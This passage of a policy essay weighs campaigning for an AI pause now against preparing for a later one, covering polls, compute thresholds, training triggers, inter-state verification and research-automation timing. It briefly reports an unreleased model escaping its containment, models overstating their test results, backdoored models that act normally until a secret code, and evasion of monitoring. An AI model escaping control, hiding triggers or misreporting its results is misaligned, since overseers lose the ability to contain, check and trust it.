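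The calculation also ignores what else campaigners could do with their time. If the same people could add one percentage point to the chance of a late pause by drafting a treaty or developing ways to monitor chips, they would gain 0.1, twice the direct gain from the campaign. No survey could detect a half-point change in the chance of a future treaty, so the best available evidence is indirect.

### Polls and the Statement on Superintelligence

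More people supported a pause on AI research than opposed it in 2023. A comment under *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* reports a survey in which 51 percent supported a pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know. YouGov found 58 to 61 percent in favour and 19 to 23 percent against, depending on the wording. The commenter thought support might be lower in the first survey because its wording was more neutral. In that survey, 70 percent said AI should be regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21 percent said it should not.

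Supporters of a pause thus outnumbered opponents by two to one, and supporters of regulation by more than three to one. Shulman and Clare are right that regulation is easier to ask for, but the gap in support is modest. The polls are weaker evidence about political capital. Majority support in 2023 did not produce a pause, and politicians also respond to how strongly people feel and to who lobbies them.

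In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Steve Bannon, who had advised Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama. In the institute's accompanying poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The question differs too much from those asked in 2023 for the results to show a trend.

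Two years after the 2023 letter, the same organisers found prominent backers on both the American left and right for a statement making a much larger demand. They should have struggled to do so if the letter had used up support, and this is the best evidence for Elmore's view. But AI also improved a great deal over those two years, which alone may have changed minds. Signing also takes little effort, and the statement has not led to a ban.

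Evidence that protests influence the companies is thinner. An organiser of a July 2026 march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google believes an earlier protest helped bring about statements by two companies on coordinated slowdowns, but says some of the reasons for this belief must stay private. The organiser also claims a smaller effect that is easier to check, saying that a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind led a journalist to ask its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about pausing if everyone else did, and that he answered.

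### Whether radical demands help moderate ones

A campaign for a pause could make milder rules look reasonable even if it never wins one. One commenter on Clare's post cited Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group that demanded net-zero emissions by 2025. The commenter thought such demands helped bring the more moderate 2050 target into the mainstream. The example is some evidence for this effect, but many other people were also pressing for the 2050 target.

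In two experiments with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical faction made people more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). This happened when the faction's tactics were radical, but not when its aims were. PauseAI mostly combines an ambitious aim with ordinary protest, so it has little reason to expect from these results that its demand alone will help moderates.

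Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks that pause campaigns will backfire. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a 2026 rebuttal, summarizes his argument and includes his reply to it. He argues that a radical demand helps only if a moderate faction is ready to benefit from it, and that a pause will appeal mainly to the radical wings of both American parties. He expects a coalition built on general dislike of AI to settle for a unilateral pause without the export controls or limits on internal use that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would start with transparency rules and outside audits, then add narrow measures for whatever danger remains.

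The newsletter *a truth worth lying for* (2026) calls Leicht's article even stronger than one by Nat Purser in the magazine Asterisk. Purser, drawing on the policy writer Dean Ball, objects that nobody seems to have a plan for turning a national pause law into an international agreement.

The rebuttal's author replies that Leicht assumes a fairly fixed political climate. AI is gaining importance to voters faster than any other issue, according to the polling firm Blue Rose Research. The author argues that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, and that people worried about extinction should join and steer it. The author expects American security officials to resist a unilateral pause, and the president to veto it or seek an international one. Leicht doubts that officials would have enough power to delay a popular pause through months or years of negotiation but lack the power or interest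 to kill it.

Both sides can cite the data-centre moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which prompted Leicht's article. A commenter pointed out that the bill contains a clause on export controls, so the coalition is not as indifferent to rivals as Leicht fears. But the bill is still a national measure. If campaigners ask for a treaty and Congress gives them a national moratorium, they will have won the kind of pause Shulman thinks does harm.

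## What a later pause would require, and whether the time has come

Waiting for a better moment to pause makes sense only if governments can stop training when that moment comes. They would need reports on large training runs, knowledge of where the chips are, the legal power to intervene, and advance agreement on what would trigger its use. For a binding international pause, rival states would also need ways to verify each other's compliance. Since 2023 the United States has gained some of this capacity and lost some, mostly for reasons that had little to do with pausing.

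### Knowing who is training what, and where

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Shulman praised this requirement and told 80,000 Hours that it would let officials step in as evidence of danger appeared. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, which would have helped officials find the chips. Both requirements ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

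Bringing back the same rule would achieve little now, because Anthropic could have trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 without passing the old threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of those models had each taken less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many had taken far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

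The threshold went out of date because software improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, what took 10^26 calculations in late 2023 takes about 10^23 in late 2026. If it falls only threefold a year, the same ability takes about 4 × 10^24. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission about general-purpose models that pass a lower threshold of 10^25 calculations. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, where the Commission could not stop a training run. Regulators would also have to lower any such threshold every year to keep up with software, and each cut would bring in more developers whose models pose little danger.

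Finding the chips may be easier. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that there are only so many giant server farms and that people can identify them, though he was explaining why a rogue AI running on them might keep quiet. PauseAI's treaty proposal (2024) lists ways to monitor chips, such as measuring energy use, inspecting data centres, tracking where the chips are and building usage reporting into them. It also helps that a few companies dominate the supply chain. But someone has to build a register of chips before a crisis, and the American government gave up the cluster reports that could have started one.

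### The power to stop a training run

In 2023 Shulman described to Patel a common rule for the United States and allied countries that would require companies to pass a government safety inspection before starting any training run larger than earlier ones by a certain amount. He did not think such a rule would be enough, because officials might lower the standard for fear of a rival, or misjudge the science. An official who cared only about staying ahead might listen to Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who dismisses the danger, over Geoffrey Hinton, who takes it seriously. Shulman hoped that studying dangerous behaviour in AI systems would bring scientists closer to agreement before officials had to choose.

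American policy now focuses on finished models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release. This adds little to the ability to pause, because companies can decline and the models have already been trained. Companies can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has published data on three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Anthropic's best public model. If AI starts to automate AI research, unreleased models like these will probably do it first.

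The Commerce Department went further on 12 June, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal proved that officials can take a leading model off the market without waiting for Congress. But export controls cover what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, so they probably would not let officials stop a training run in Texas. According to The Information, the government was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. While the rules remain secret, companies cannot prepare for them and China has no reason to trust them.

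Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). Such a law would fill the largest gap. However, Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects them to be more willing to legislate. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

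### What would start the pause

A trigger is a measurable event, agreed in advance, that starts a pause. Companies have experimented with triggers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it.

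So a company can act on warning signs within weeks. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when to resume. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the August statement. Three days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). As Shulman warned, the companies pausing are the ones most willing to admit the danger.

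On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that all the labs adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p_i to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over N pieces

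log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower is better.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (log-perplexity) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore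 have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could worsen a model's text-prediction score without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, share his worry that developers could game the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they point out that developers could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly. They consider the limit good but weaker than other proposals.

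Kaplan would also track a model's ability once all its training is done, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A trigger based on research speed would fit Shulman's argument best, because he wants the pause to come when that speed is about to rise sharply. But the labs would have to measure that speed honestly, and a lab that wanted to continue would have a reason to report a low figure.

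For now the proposal adds better data but no power to stop anyone. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman named no starting limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* instead proposes a treaty under which a pause begins when government safety institutes find the risk unacceptable. That would take the decision away from the companies, but a national institute might hesitate to stop its own country's industry.

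Labs that agree on limits among themselves also face legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage a joint pause. The suit is much less of an obstacle to a government-ordered pause, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

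### How rival states could check each other

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman told Wiblin that it is very hard for two hostile governments to come to trust the same AI. Russian or Chinese agencies cannot find every hidden flaw in a large American program, and a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret code. Exchanging source code would help but would not be enough, since people have planted vulnerabilities even in open-source projects. Shulman suggested that a country with weaker AI could use it to cross-examine a rival's stronger one, because checking an argument is easier than finding it. He also urged governments to fund research on detecting hidden loyalties, which they need anyway to trust their own contractors.

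A pause requires less than this. Inspectors would have to find out whether a large training run was under way, which they could do without knowing whether the model had hidden goals. The harder problem would return when the pause ended and each side wanted proof that the other's new models were safe.

The United States and China have no agreement to limit training, so nobody has tried these methods between rivals on the scale a pause would need. If nuclear testing is a guide, states could probably agree on data centres sooner than on research into algorithms, which leaves an inspector little to see. American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, after almost five years of talks. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

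### Whether the late period has begun

In Shulman's account, the acceleration begins when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 percent, and a pause is most valuable when AI is close to doing all the research.

AI has not reached the later point. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In another test, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers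 who posed the questions rejected both results.

The earlier point is harder to judge. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, but writing code is only part of a researcher's work. If coding took up a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, overall productivity is multiplied by 1/((1 − s) + s/k). With coding five times faster, productivity rises by 32 percent if coding was 30 percent of the work, which is below Shulman's range, and by 67 percent if it was half, which is well inside the range. Judging whether this point has been reached therefore requires figures on how researchers spend their time, not just on how much of the code AI writes.

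OpenAI's perplexity data suggest that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. We would expect an acceleration like this if AI were already speeding up research, but larger training runs or better data could also produce it. The estimate of the faster rate is also based on less than a year of models from one company.

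Forecasters disagree about how soon full automation will come. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics. In a debate on his podcast later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil said there was about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

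On this evidence, the run-up Shulman described has probably started, but the period when he thinks a pause would do the most good has not. Even by Erdil's odds, there is a one-in-five chance that this period will begin and end within about two years.

### The moment may pass first

The main objection to waiting is that governments may recognise the right moment too late, or have no treaty ready when it comes. Suppose they take 3 months to notice that AI has taken over AI research, 24 to negotiate a treaty and 6 to set up inspections. The pause would then begin after 33 months. On the figures Shulman gave Patel, software would take less than 23 months to go through every doubling the hardware allows. At Forethought's slower median rate, it would still double about five times before the pause, a 32-fold gain.

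If the treaty and the inspectors are already in place, noticing might take 3 months, and deciding and enforcing one month each. The pause would then begin after 5 months, before the end of the first doubling on either estimate. The numbers are invented, but on any realistic assumption negotiation takes most of the time without a treaty, and it is the part that governments can do beforehand.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher said that if American companies race ahead of China, they will have only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. He argued for a treaty instead. Shulman hopes the leader would have more time than that, but he also prefers a deal.

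The objection is strong against anyone who takes Shulman's argument as a reason to do nothing yet, but weaker against Shulman himself, who praised reporting rules and wanted governments to supervise the companies well before any pause. He has said less about how a treaty would be ready in time. He expects clear evidence of danger to create political momentum, but that evidence could arrive with only months left to act.

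### Where preparing for a pause and demanding one agree

PauseAI wants a treaty that every United Nations member state would have to sign. The treaty's safety agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Developers could train a general model more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had over 10^12 parameters, took over 10^25 calculations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Today's leading models are far beyond GPT-4, so the treaty would stop frontier training immediately, and permanently if nobody found a way to guarantee safety.

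Karnofsky's ideal in 2023 was fairly similar. In *We're not ready* he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause work on stronger general AI, on the chips for training it and on algorithms that would help. Developers would then advance in small steps with further pauses between them, perhaps for decades. He would probably have welcomed a partial pause in the US if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if it started with weak enforcement and no limits on chips. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Still, Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, which supports Karnofsky's distrust of executive orders.

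| Measure | Shulman | Karnofsky in 2023 | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced global pause now | Might support it, but expects more benefit later | Would choose it if others agreed | Main demand |
| American pause by law, without China | Opposes it, because it narrows the US lead | Probably good | Wants it right away |
| Limits on chips as well as training | Criticised the 2023 letter for leaving chips out | Part of his ideal, not a condition | Part of its long-term policy |
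| Work before a pause | Reporting and government supervision | Agreed conditions for pausing | Tracking chips and inspecting data centres |

Karnofsky saw agreed conditions as a way to bring in people who thought the danger was distant or small. For example, someone who doubts that AI will soon be able to help build biological weapons can still agree to a pause if tests show that it can. He thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that a pause needs preparation. Such agreement was mostly a hope in 2023, but by late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly proposing conditions under which development should slow or stop.

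People who want to prepare for a later pause and people who want to pause now could write almost the same law. Both need developers to report their training runs, officials to know where the chips are, and an agency with inspectors and the power to stop a run. PauseAI would set the limit on training runs at or below the size of today's, while Shulman would allow larger runs until AI came close to automating its own research. The two sides would also have to decide whether the limit should take effect before China accepts one. Karnofsky's view on that question in 2023 was closer to PauseAI's than to Shulman's.
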